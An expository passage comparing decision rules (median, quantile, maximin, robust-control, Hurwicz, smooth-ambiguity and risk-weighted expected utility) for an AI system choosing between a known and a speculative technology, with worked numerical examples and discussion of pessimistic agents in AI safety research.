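Suppose a different technology has a 51 per cent chance of returning 1.31 dollars per dollar spent and a 49 per cent chance of doing 100 dollars of damage per dollar spent. Its median return is 1.31 dollars, so the median rule ranks it above a sure return of 1.30 dollars, although its expected value is about −48 dollars. With a budget of 10 billion dollars, an AI system following the rule would accept a 49 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage for a 51 per cent chance of gaining 100 million dollars more than the sure option returns.

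A commenter called Lumifer made the same objection to *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Lumifer imagined a policy that could lead to one pony, two ponies or the conversion of the universe into paperclips, where the median outcome is one pony.

Manski recognised a milder form of the problem. A median chooser is indifferent between two technologies with the same median, even if one is better in some respects and worse in none. Making the speculative option's net harm −4,000 instead of −4 would not lower its rank. He suggests breaking ties with another quantile, so if two technologies both had a median of 0, a system might then compare their 10 per cent quantiles. That would distinguish −4 from −4,000 under forecast B or C. It would not stop the system from accepting the 49 per cent chance of disaster, because medians of 1.31 and 1.3 are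 not tied.

Rostek accepts that quantiles do not capture any preference for diversification, and writes that people should not use them where the spread of outcomes is a concern. A spread from −4 to 30 is surely a concern for anyone allocating a public budget. Her recommendation fits better when outcomes, such as school grades or careers, can be ranked but have no meaningful distances between them.

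### Three projects judged separately or together

The median also depends on how the system groups its decisions. Suppose a project has a 40 per cent chance of returning 3 and otherwise returns nothing, and the alternative is a sure 0.9. The project's median is 0, so the system takes the 0.9. If it faces three independent choices like this and judges each separately, it ends up with 2.7.

Now suppose the system considers the three projects as a set. The probability that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent, and the probability that exactly one succeeds is 43.2 per cent. These add up to 64.8 per cent, which is more than half, so the median total is 3. The system therefore prefers the set to a sure 2.7, although the projects themselves are unchanged. An expected-value maximiser would accept the projects whether it considered them singly or together, since each is worth 1.2 on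 average and all three are worth 3.6.

The difference arises because medians, unlike averages, do not add up. As Manski put it, quantiles "do not iterate", so one cannot find the median of a gamble made of smaller gambles by taking the median of their medians. This causes trouble when decisions come in sequence. A system might approve the set of three projects, then cancel each one in favour of 0.9 when its turn comes, finishing with the 2.7 that it had ranked lower at the start. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016), which applies quantiles to sequential problems in AI, warns that deciding step by step with such preferences may lead to dominated results, meaning that another plan would have been at least as good in every case and better in some.

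De Castro and Galvao (2019), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, developed a model that makes quantile choices consistent over time. The chooser maximises a quantile of future utilities, and the value of a plan at each stage is the utility received now plus the discounted quantile of its value at the next stage. Leaving out the discounting, we can apply this to the three projects by starting with the last, which has a median of 0. The second project followed by the last therefore also has a value of 0, and so does the whole sequence. Because the formula judges one stage at a time, the system's choices stay consistent, but it refuses all three projects even though their combined median is 3.

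### The median of a whole policy

Armstrong proposes that the system treat all its future decisions as a single "ultra-choice". It lists every policy it could follow across those decisions, works out the median result of each, and chooses the policy with the best median. Ranking policies by their median satisfies completeness and transitivity but violates independence, the condition that protects a chooser from some money pumps. Armstrong argues that violating independence does little harm to a system that chooses only once and then follows the chosen policy.

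Armstrong also argues that a policy chosen this way will usually be close to the one with the highest expected value. Over many separate decisions, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, and the median moves towards the mean. Suppose someone can accept any number of independent bets that cost the same amount and have the same probability of paying one pound. He calculates that a median maximiser's expected winnings would be less than one pound below a mean maximiser's, however many bets there were. The two still differ on rare, extreme gambles. A median maximiser would refuse a stranger who asks for money in return for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward, unless it expected to meet a huge number of such strangers.

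His example of what can go wrong concerns seatbelts. Suppose each car journey without a seatbelt carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and a person will make 40,000 journeys. The lifetime risk is about 33 per cent, so a median maximiser who considers only car journeys never wears one. Armstrong replies that life contains many other small risks, which together are likely to exceed 50 per cent, so the person would have to take precautions against most of them. But he acknowledges that they would stop once the chance of death fell just below half. Counting injuries as well improves the result, because the person must then keep the combined chance of injury or death below half, and injury accounts for most of that chance.

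AlexMennen, another commenter, found this unconvincing because a median maximiser has no reason to stop an event from getting worse once it is bad enough to fall in the worse half of outcomes. A median maximiser would pay nothing for house insurance, since losing a house falls in that half with or without the payout. Armstrong replied that when someone makes enough different decisions, outcomes far from the median of a single decision start to affect the median of their combined result.

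The examples in this section support both of them. Suppose the system expects many offers of the gamble with a 49 per cent chance of disaster, each with a sure 1.3 as the alternative. It won't accept two, because its chance of avoiding disaster would be only about 26 per cent. If it accepts exactly one, it still has a 51 per cent chance of finishing slightly ahead, so that policy has the best median. For the three projects, the best policy is to accept two and take 0.9 in place of the other, for a median of 3.9. The system no longer changes its mind partway through, but it treats identical offers differently.

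Judging whole policies also brings back the problem that made the median attractive, because the choice again depends on the estimated payoff of a large success. If the system divides its money equally between 100 independent technologies like the speculative option, the median return is about 1.9 under the equal-weight average, and the system chooses them over the known option. If the payoff of a large success is 15 instead of 30, the median falls to about 0.9 and the system chooses the known option. When a single 10-billion-dollar commitment is much larger than the system's other decisions, the policy's median stays close to the commitment's own median, so the chance of a large success or a disaster still has little effect.

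### Lower quantiles and trimmed averages

Another repair is to use a quantile lower than the median. The 10 per cent quantile of the gamble with a 49 per cent chance of disaster is −100, so the system rejects it. But if the chance of disaster falls to 9 per cent, the quantile rises to 1.31 and the system accepts the gamble, although its expected value is about −7.8. With any quantile above zero, the system ignores a disaster whose probability is low enough.

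A lower quantile doesn't remove the effect of grouping either. The three projects have a 10 per cent quantile of 0, both separately and together, so the system chooses the sure amounts. With 100 such projects, the 10 per cent quantile of the total is 102, so it chooses the projects over a sure 90. Someone also has to choose the quantile. When several people favour different ones, *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) finds that combining their preferences can amount to using one person's quantile.

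A third approach, the "truncated mean", discards an equal share of probability from the top and bottom of the distribution and averages what remains. Discarding nothing gives the ordinary mean, and discarding almost half from each end gives the median. An AI using this method would reject the gamble with a 49 per cent chance of disaster, because most of that 49 per cent remains after trimming. If it trimmed 2 per cent from each end, it would also approve the three projects, both separately and together.

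Whether the speculative option wins depends on how much is trimmed. Under the equal-weight average, removing 2 per cent from each end gives it a mean of 1.49, and it wins. Removing 3 per cent lowers its mean to 1.25, and the known option wins. Trimming can also exclude a danger that an ordinary average would include. In the earlier variation with a 2 per cent chance of severe damage, the known option won on expected value. A 2 per cent trim removes that damage from the calculation and leaves the speculative option with an average of 1.41, so the system would choose it.

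Small risks also accumulate when the system trims each decision separately, as in the seatbelt problem but with a lower threshold. Suppose a project returns 1.31 dollars per dollar spent but has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing 100 dollars of damage per dollar. A system that trims 2 per cent would choose it over a certain return of 1.30. Approving 200 such projects, if they were independent, would carry about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

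In *Mean of quantiles* (2015), Armstrong suggested averaging the 25, 50 and 75 per cent quantiles instead. For the speculative option under the equal-weight average, these are 0, 0 and 1.5, so its score is 0.5 and the known option wins. The gamble with a 49 per cent chance of disaster scores about −32 and loses, but it would win if the chance of disaster were 24 per cent. Using more quantiles brings the score closer to the mean, and Armstrong notes that with enough of them the system would again fund tiny chances of enormous rewards.

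A commenter called Houshalter proposed drawing a fixed number of outcomes at random, averaging them, repeating this many times and taking the median of the averages. With 100 outcomes in each draw, the method roughly ignores anything less likely than 1 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the median return on 100 independent technologies, so it gives the speculative option a value of about 1.9. But the system would still be making only one investment, which would probably return nothing or do harm.

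Lumifer asked what would make one compromise between the median and the mean better than another. Houshalter replied that the better one is the one that more closely matches the behaviour people want. By that standard, a principal would need to know whether it wanted the speculative option before it could choose between trimming 2 per cent and trimming 3 per cent.

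## The case for guarding against the worst case

A system that uses the median or a low quantile ignores any disaster that is unlikely enough. Worst-case rules start from how badly each option could turn out. The simplest needs no probabilities, and the others use probabilities but allow for errors in them.

### From the worst outcome to the worst forecast

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed maximin, the oldest of these rules, for problems in statistics. A system that follows it chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the running example, that is the known option, whose worst outcome is 1.2, compared with −4 for the speculative option.

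Maximin makes no use of the forecasts. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, describe a rule that does. They consider someone who has too little information to settle on one set of probabilities and therefore regards several as possible. This person calculates the expected utility of an option under each forecast and judges the option by the lowest result. In symbols, the value of an option f is

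min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of forecasts, u is the utility of each outcome, and E_P is the average under forecast P. The rule is called maxmin expected utility. Counting dollars at face value, the speculative option is worth −0.29, its expected value under forecast C. The known option is worth 1.3 under every forecast, and it wins again, though by a much smaller margin.

Strictly, the set C also contains every blend of forecasts A, B and C, but this makes no difference because a blend's expected value can't be lower than that of the worst forecast in it. The size of the set matters a great deal. The rule is ordinary expected utility if the set contains a single forecast, and maximin if it contains every conceivable forecast, including one in which net harm is certain.

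Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people choose this way exactly when their preferences meet five conditions. Three are standard: a consistent ranking of all options, continuity, and the rule that an option at least as good as another in every possible situation is at least as good overall. The fourth, certainty independence, is a weaker version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence. Mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome must not change their order, but mixing each with the same uncertain outcome may.

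The distinctive condition is the fifth, uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. Suppose technology X returns 3 dollars per dollar if the climate is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide and nothing otherwise, while technology Y does the reverse. Forecasts of the chance of high sensitivity range from 20 to 80 per cent. Each technology then has a lowest expected value of 0.6, but splitting the money equally between them returns 1.5 in either case. A system using maxmin expected utility would prefer a sure return of 1 to X or Y alone, and would prefer the split to both. Raiffa's coin toss between black and yellow similarly made the chance of winning independent of the unknown mix of colours in Ellsberg's urn.

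### Charging for distance from a reference forecast

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a third rule from robust control, a branch of engineering concerned with machines that must keep working when the designer's equations are slightly wrong. The system starts with one reference forecast and considers every way its probabilities might be wrong. Barnett and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which one player chooses the action and an imaginary opponent chooses the probabilities that make that action look worst. The opponent is penalized more the further those probabilities are from the reference forecast.

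The usual measure of distance is relative entropy. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the opponent's probability and the reference probability for each outcome, and averages these using the opponent's probabilities. The result is zero when the two forecasts agree. If ξ is the charge per unit of distance and P the reference forecast, the value of an option works out as

−ξ × ln E_P[exp(−u/ξ)].

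The opponent's probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(−u/ξ) and rescaled so that they add up to one. The worse an outcome is, the more its share grows. The table shows the result for the speculative option, with the equal-weight average as the reference forecast.

| Charge (ξ) | Opponent's chance of large success | Opponent's chance of net harm | Value of the speculative option |
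|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 7% | 11.7% | 1.95 |
| 100 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 1.67 |
| 50 | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 14.9% | 0.90 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 90.8% | −1.95 |

The known option's value stays within a cent of 1.3 throughout, so the system switches to that option when the charge falls below about 38. With an unlimited charge, the rule is the same as maximizing expected value. As the charge approaches zero, the speculative option's value approaches −4 and the rule becomes maximin.

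This rule deals with one kind of misspecification, in which the listed outcomes are right but their probabilities are wrong. It cannot account for an outcome to which the reference forecast gives zero probability, because giving that outcome any probability makes the relative entropy infinite. The rule would therefore still leave out the severe damage that forecasts A, B and C all omit, however small the penalty on relative entropy.

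### What speaks for caution

A maximin chooser needs only a list of outcomes and a ranking of them, which is an advantage when the probabilities are as disputed as they are here. The chance of a large success is 15 times as high in forecast A as in forecast C, and nobody has a record of similar technologies that would show which is closer. Wald, as quoted by Gilboa and Schmeidler, thought his rule generally reasonable when a prior distribution (a set of starting probabilities) "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Gilboa and Schmeidler's own rule requires more information than Wald's, but the principal still doesn't have to say how likely each forecast is to be right.

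The moral argument for caution is that someone who never agreed to the gamble has a complaint against the principal if it ruins their harvest, while it is less clear that anyone has an equal complaint about a benefit they never received. A public body might therefore accept a smaller average return to avoid causing damage. The argument is most persuasive when rejecting the speculative option leaves everyone reasonably safe, as in the running example, where the known option returns at least 1.2.

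The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its best-known use. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which institutions people would choose if none of them knew what their own place in society would be, and argued that they would protect the worst-off. He thought maximin suited only situations where probabilities are unreliable, where the chooser cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and where the other options could have intolerable outcomes. The running example meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if a return of 30 would do the principal little more good than a return of 1.2, which seems unlikely for a technology that might supply abundant clean energy.

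### The flight to Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of Rawls's book, the economist John Harsanyi attacks the rule by imagining a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death. A maximin chooser must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash and however good the other job. Anyone who lived this way could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

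Harsanyi identifies the fault as a failure of continuity. He writes that it is irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on a remote possibility, regardless of how improbable it is. In the running example, a maximin system would likewise still choose the known option if the speculative option had a 99 per cent chance of returning 30 and a one-in-a-billion chance of −4.

The known option's worst case is 1.2 only because the example leaves out remote accidents. A solar farm could conceivably start a fire that destroys a town. If a planner adds such events, maximin favours the option whose worst listed accident is less severe, and that may depend mostly on how long someone spent imagining accidents.

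Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only when the option it favours also has an expected utility close to the highest available. The cautious principal described earlier is an example, because that principal would choose the known option by maximising expected utility, without needing maximin.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, replies that people often mistake this for a technical disagreement about decision theory. In his account, Rawls left probabilities out in order to represent people as autonomous and as owing one another reasons. Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of occupying each position to get an impersonal standpoint that combines everyone's utility. On this view, whether to use probabilities is a moral question. This is a fair defence of Rawls's project, and it applies to a budget to the extent that the principal asks what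 the people exposed to the harm could reasonably accept.

The argument about who bears the harm supports giving losses more weight than gains, but it doesn't justify maximin, the most extreme such weighting, which gives the worst-off absolute priority. Harsanyi describes two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. A doctor following Rawls's principle would have to treat the patient with cancer. A principal who wants harm to count for more than missed benefit can instead give harm a larger negative utility, as the cautious principal did.

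Maxmin expected utility also avoids the problem in the Chicago example. Suppose the dull job has a utility of 0, the good job 1 and death −100,000, and every forecast puts the chance of a crash at one in a million or less. The lowest expected utility of the Chicago job is then about 0.9, which is higher than the dull job's 0, so the New Yorker takes the plane. An unlikely outcome determines the choice only if some forecast in the set gives it a high enough probability.

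### Who chooses the forecasts

That reply makes the choice depend on which forecasts are in the set. If the principal removes forecast C, the lowest expected value of the speculative option rises from −0.29 to 1.48, and the system puts 10 billion dollars into it. The pessimistic group of experts can therefore veto the option, even if the principal thinks the group is probably wrong. Under maxmin expected utility, an opponent can block a project by getting one pessimistic forecast into the set, just as a promoter can gain by exaggerating under expected value.

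Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that a person whose preferences meet its conditions acts as if using some set of forecasts. An observer could work out that set from enough of the person's choices. But a principal writing instructions for an AI system wants guidance before making those choices, and the theorem doesn't supply the set.

One answer is to decide which forecasts to include by how well the evidence supports them, as some of the artificial agents described below do. Pilot projects could then rule some of them out. Another answer is to give the best case some weight too, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed.

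The robust-control approach offers a third answer, because a principal can inspect the opponent's probabilities before accepting the charge that produces them. Barnett and colleagues recommend this check, following a suggestion the statistician I. J. Good made in 1952. They show what each degree of caution implies without choosing the right one for society. With a charge of 50, the system acts as if the chance of a large success were 4 per cent instead of 7, which is well within the range of the three forecasts. With a charge of 1, it acts as if the chance of net harm were 91 per cent, which is far from what any of the experts believes. The check can therefore rule out absurd charges, though it can't establish the correct one.

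### When caution favours the speculative option

So far, every worst-case rule has led to the known option unless somebody removed the pessimistic forecast or made the charge large. This depends on the assumption that only the money is at risk. Suppose instead that the world may be in a mild or a severe state, and that the figures measure how well off people are once climate damage is included.

| | Mild state | Severe state |
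|---|---|---|
| Known option | +1.3 | −10 |
| Speculative option | 0 | −6 |

The speculative option is wasted in the mild state but prevents a good deal of damage in the severe one. The speculative option's worst outcome is −6 and the known option's is −10, so a maximin system chooses the speculative one.

Maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its least favourable forecast, can favour the speculative option when expected value favours the known one. If three forecasts put the chance of the severe state at 10, 20 and 30 per cent, the average is 20 per cent. At that average, the known option has an expected value of −0.96 and the speculative option −1.2, so an expected-value maximiser chooses the known option. Both options do worst under the 30 per cent forecast, where the known option has an expected value of −2.09 and the speculative option −1.8, so a system using maxmin expected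 utility chooses the speculative option.

This reversal requires the technology to work when it is needed. If it might fail in the severe state, its worst outcome would also be −10, and if it might make matters worse, its worst outcome would be below −10. A vaccine platform or an energy source might meet this requirement better than solar geoengineering.

Barnett and colleagues find a similar effect in a much more detailed setting. They calculate the best policy for an imaginary planner who repeatedly decides how much to invest in ordinary capital, how much carbon to emit and how much to spend on research into a fully green technology. Two sudden events can occur. The planner can learn how severe the damage from further warming will be, and a technological breakthrough can end emissions. The planner allows for being wrong about the productivity of capital, the response of the climate to emissions,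 the damage from warming and the chance of a breakthrough.

With no aversion to ambiguity or misspecification, the planner initially spends 0.63 per cent of output on research. The share rises to 1.44 per cent with moderate aversion and 3.34 per cent with stronger aversion. Emissions change far less, falling from 9.32 billion tonnes of carbon to 9.01 and 8.48. Doubts about the breakthrough have the largest effect. When the planner worries about the breakthrough alone, research spending rises to 1.23 per cent with moderate aversion and 2.23 per cent with stronger aversion. Worrying only about the productivity of capital slightly reduces research spending.

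Doubting a technology can make a planner spend more on it. Barnett and colleagues explain this seemingly odd result by two opposing forces. One is that the planner guards against success taking longer than expected, which makes research less attractive. In a simplified version with no event revealing the severity of damage, the median wait for a breakthrough is about 33 years under the reference probabilities. The planner acts as if it were about 43 years with moderate aversion and 66 with stronger aversion.

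However, a breakthrough removes a major source of uncertainty. As the planner becomes more averse to uncertainty, its valuation of a future without the technology falls sharply, because many bad surprises remain possible in that future. Its valuation of a future with the technology falls much less. The reward for success is the difference between the two valuations, so it grows with the planner's aversion. Over much of the range of aversion, this larger reward outweighs the longer wait.

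The first force can dominate when aversion is extreme. The next table shows research spending in the simplified version. As before, a lower charge means more aversion, but these charges can't be compared with those in the running example because Barnett and colleagues measure utility differently.

| Charge | Research spending as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.75% |
| 0.10 | 1.51% |
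| 0.05 | 2.83% |
| 0.01 | 2.88% |
| 0.009 | 2.43% |
| 0.008 | 2.00% |
| 0.007 | 1.55% |

At the lowest charge, the planner is so pessimistic about ever succeeding that spending falls to just over half its peak, which is still about twice what a planner with no aversion would spend.

The plausibility check raises some doubt about the higher spending levels. In the full version, the breakthrough has a 60 per cent chance of arriving before the news about damage under the reference probabilities, but a planner with stronger aversion acts as if that chance were 22 per cent. Some principals would find this prudent and others excessive.

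The result also has little bearing on technologies that could do harm. Research in this setting can take a long time or never succeed, but it cannot damage the climate, so no outcome corresponds to the running example's −4. The result supports cautious spending on a technology like fusion. For solar geoengineering, a planner would have to weigh the risk of causing damage against the risk of lacking a remedy, and guarding against one makes it harder to guard against the other.

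### Pessimism built into artificial agents

AI researchers have designed agents that reason about the worst case from the start. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised one that learns by receiving rewards. It also has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It holds a long list of hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, each with a weight, and updates the weights using what it has observed.
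2. It takes the hypotheses in order of weight, heaviest first, until together they account for more than a chosen share β of the total, such as 95 per cent.
3. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward under those hypotheses is highest.
4. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights, and estimates what the mentor would earn. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero, the mentor acts instead.

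The second step is a way of choosing the set of forecasts, and the third applies maxmin expected utility to that set. Suppose the evidence gives forecasts A, B and C weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With β at 75 per cent, the set contains only A and B, and the agent would choose the speculative option. With β at 90 per cent, it contains all three, and the agent would choose the known option. Someone must still choose β, but using the same β for every decision would make it harder to rig the set for one project.

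Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of asking the mentor for help falls towards zero. Their safety result covers a broad class of events that have never happened before. For any such event, a large enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it, even if the designers can't describe the event.

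The proof uses a pessimistic hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. Observations made before the event can't distinguish the two, so the pessimistic hypothesis keeps its weight relative to the true one. If β is large enough, the pessimistic hypothesis is in the set, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the pessimistic hypothesis's initial weight. If that weight is one in a thousand, limiting the probability of failure to 1 per cent requires a β of 99.999 per cent.

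The twin argument applies equally to good events. Nobody has opened a commercial fusion plant, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first one to its mentor. That may be right for a 10-billion-dollar decision, but it means the principal hasn't really delegated the choice. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that the agent's calculations are feasible only with very simple hypotheses, and their proofs assume that the true hypothesis is on the list.

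The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, which relaxes the last assumption. The world is more complicated than any agent inside it, so an agent can hardly expect to have a complete and correct description of it. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism can therefore be a set of probability distributions, which specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set.

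In the running example, such a hypothesis might be only that a large success has at least an 8 per cent chance and net harm at most a 20 per cent chance. In the least favourable forecast consistent with this, the chances are exactly 8 and 20 per cent, and the technology fails the rest of the time. Its expected value is then 1.6, so the speculative option wins. If the minimum chance of a large success were 6 per cent, the expected value would be 1.0 and the known option would win. Experts might be able to defend two limits like these even if they could not defend a complete forecast.

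Recent work has begun to examine how well such agents learn. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes problems where the agent knows only a minimum for the average of a recommended action's reward plus a score for the state that follows. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard learning agents in worst-case performance. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers how much computation is needed for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown payoffs. A one-time decision is a harder test than any of these because the agent has no chance to learn from the result.

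Worst-case reasoning can also screen decisions made by another rule. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The average of the members' estimates of harm may be lower than the correct estimate, but the highest can't be. Suppose a principal forbids any project with more than a 15 per cent chance of net harm. In the running example, the speculative option passes if judged by the equal-weight average of 11.7 per cent, but fails if judged by the highest estimate, Forecast C's 20 per cent.

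Theories are rarely equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues rank them by weight. They keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If A, B and C have weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, an α of 0.3 excludes C. The highest remaining estimate of harm is then 10 per cent, so the speculative option passes. An α of 0.1 keeps C, and the option fails.

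A test of the filter used a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds. A reward above a certain threshold made the machine explode and ended the game, so pursuing high rewards was dangerous. Over 10,000 games, with α close to 1, the filter blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned very little. With values in between, it performed much like a filter that averaged the estimates, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

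Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, and their mathematical guarantee makes it hard to avoid. For 95 per cent confidence that the filter never understates the harm, α must be below 5 per cent of the true theory's initial weight. If A, B and C began with equal weights, α would have to be below about 1.7 per cent. The system could then disregard forecast C only once the evidence against it was overwhelming.

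## Rules between the average and the worst case

Under maxmin expected utility, forecast C alone keeps the budget out of the speculative option. Other rules give a pessimistic forecast more influence than an average would, but the other forecasts still affect the choice.

### Weighing the worst forecast against the best

Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which dates from 1951, asks the principal for one number, the weight w that the worst case deserves. The best case receives the rest. Applied to forecasts, the value of an option is

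w × (lowest expected value) + (1 − w) × (highest expected value).

When w, the weight on the worst forecast, is 100 per cent, this rule is maxmin expected utility. When w is zero, the system uses only the most favourable forecast. The speculative option is worth −0.29w + 4.675(1 − w), which exceeds the known option's 1.3 as long as w is below 68 per cent. A principal who counted the worst forecast twice as heavily as the best would set w at about 67 per cent, and would therefore still choose the speculative option by a small margin.

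The main objection is that forecast B has no effect on the result. If 98 more groups of experts produced forecasts identical to C, the result would still not change, because the one optimistic group's forecast would remain the best case. That makes the rule easy to exploit. With w at 80 per cent, the speculative option is worth 0.70 and loses, but a promoter could reverse the decision by adding a single forecast with an expected value of 7.7.

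A defender of Hurwicz's rule can reply that he meant it for people who cannot say which forecasts are more plausible. On this view, a principal who can say should first screen the forecasts, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, and apply the rule to those that remain. The reply is reasonable, but the decision then depends mostly on which forecasts pass the screening.

A low w also discourages hedging. In the earlier example, two technologies each return 3 in one kind of climate and nothing in the other, and forecasts of each one's chance of success range from 20 to 80 per cent. Splitting the money between them returns 1.5 for certain. With w at 30 per cent, each technology alone is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.4, or 1.86, so the system would reject the split. A principal who wants the system to hedge has to set w above 50 per cent. With w between 50 and 68 per cent, it would split the money in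 this case and still choose the speculative option in the running example.

### Averaging with a penalty for disagreement

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that uses every forecast. It is called smooth ambiguity aversion, and the value of an option is

Σ μᵢ × φ(Eᵢ[u]),

where μᵢ is the weight on forecast i, Eᵢ[u] is the option's expected utility under that forecast, and φ is a curve that rises more and more slowly. An improvement under a forecast that is already favourable therefore counts for less than the same improvement under a bad one. The more sharply φ bends, the more the chooser dislikes disagreement between forecasts. Formenti describes this as the alternative closest in spirit to the Bayesian approach, in which the chooser simply averages over everything uncertain.

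One convenient curve is φ(x) = −exp(−x/κ), where a smaller κ means more aversion. Converted back into dollars, the value becomes

−κ × ln Σ μᵢ exp(−Eᵢ[u]/κ).

This has the same form as the robust-control formula, with forecasts in place of outcomes. *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty* (Römer, Huang and Römer, 2025) derives it the same way. In that paper, an imaginary opponent changes the weights on climate models, and κ is the penalty for doing so. The table applies the formula to the speculative option, starting from equal weights.

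| κ | Opponent's weight on A | Opponent's weight on B | Opponent's weight on C | Value of the speculative option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.95 |
| 10 | 25% | 34% | 41% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 18% | 34% | 48% | 1.56 |
| 2.8 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 1.30 |
| 1 | under 1% | 15% | 85% | 0.64 |

The system switches to the known option when κ falls below about 2.8. At that value, the opponent treats forecast C as nearly six times as likely as forecast A, and a principal can judge whether that is more cautious than it wants.

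Robust control, as applied earlier, penalised the speculative option for its spread of outcomes, and would have done so even if all the experts had agreed on the odds. The smooth rule penalises only disagreement about the odds, so if all three groups of experts had forecast the equal-weight average, the speculative option would be worth 1.95 at every κ.

An expected-value maximiser will ask why a system that has weights for the forecasts doesn't use them to combine the forecasts into one set of probabilities. A group of experts may have good reasons for the odds within its forecast, while equal weights on the groups may reflect only ignorance. That is a fair reason for some caution, but it doesn't determine how much. Römer and colleagues know of no estimate of κ based on an account of individual choice, and they write that it is unclear whether moral argument or observed behaviour should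 determine its value. They try 5, 10 and 15, following comparable studies. Those values would mean something different in the running example, which measures welfare on another scale.

An auditor might find it easier to check whether an AI system follows the smooth rule than whether it follows maxmin expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, develops a statistical test of how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. Helzner notes that the smooth rule would be easier to use in such a test than maxmin, because taking the minimum over forecasts creates kinks that interfere with standard fitting methods.

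### Giving less weight to the better outcomes

A principal that fully trusts the odds may still dislike a gamble. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two tosses of a fair coin, with payoffs already measured in utility. One wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The other wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them, although few people would be.

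The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that can tell them apart, called risk-weighted expected utility. It arranges the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the worst, and adds each step up in utility after weighting it:

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better, p₃ the probability of the third-worst or better, and so on. The function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement is weighted by only 0.25. The small coin toss is then worth −1 + 0.25 × 11, or 1.75, and the large one about −500,000.

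Using the equal-weight average, utility equal to dollars and r(p) = p², the speculative option is worth

−4 + 0.883² × 4 + 0.283² × 1.5 + 0.07² × 28.5 = −0.62.

The known option returns at least 1.2 and wins easily. Most of the speculative option's fall in value comes from the step from a modest success to a large one, which adds about 2.0 to its expected value but only 0.14 under this rule. Even forecast A, the most favourable, gives the speculative option a value of 0.49. Under the average forecast, a much milder attitude to risk is enough to reverse the expected-value decision: an exponent of about 1.12 instead of 2, which makes a 7 per cent chance count as roughly 5 per cent.

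The best evidence that many people reason in this way comes from a problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Most people choose a guaranteed $1 million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most then choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In both pairs, choosing the chance of $5 million means replacing an 11 per cent chance of $1 million with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, so no assignment of utilities to money can make both choices maximise expected utility.

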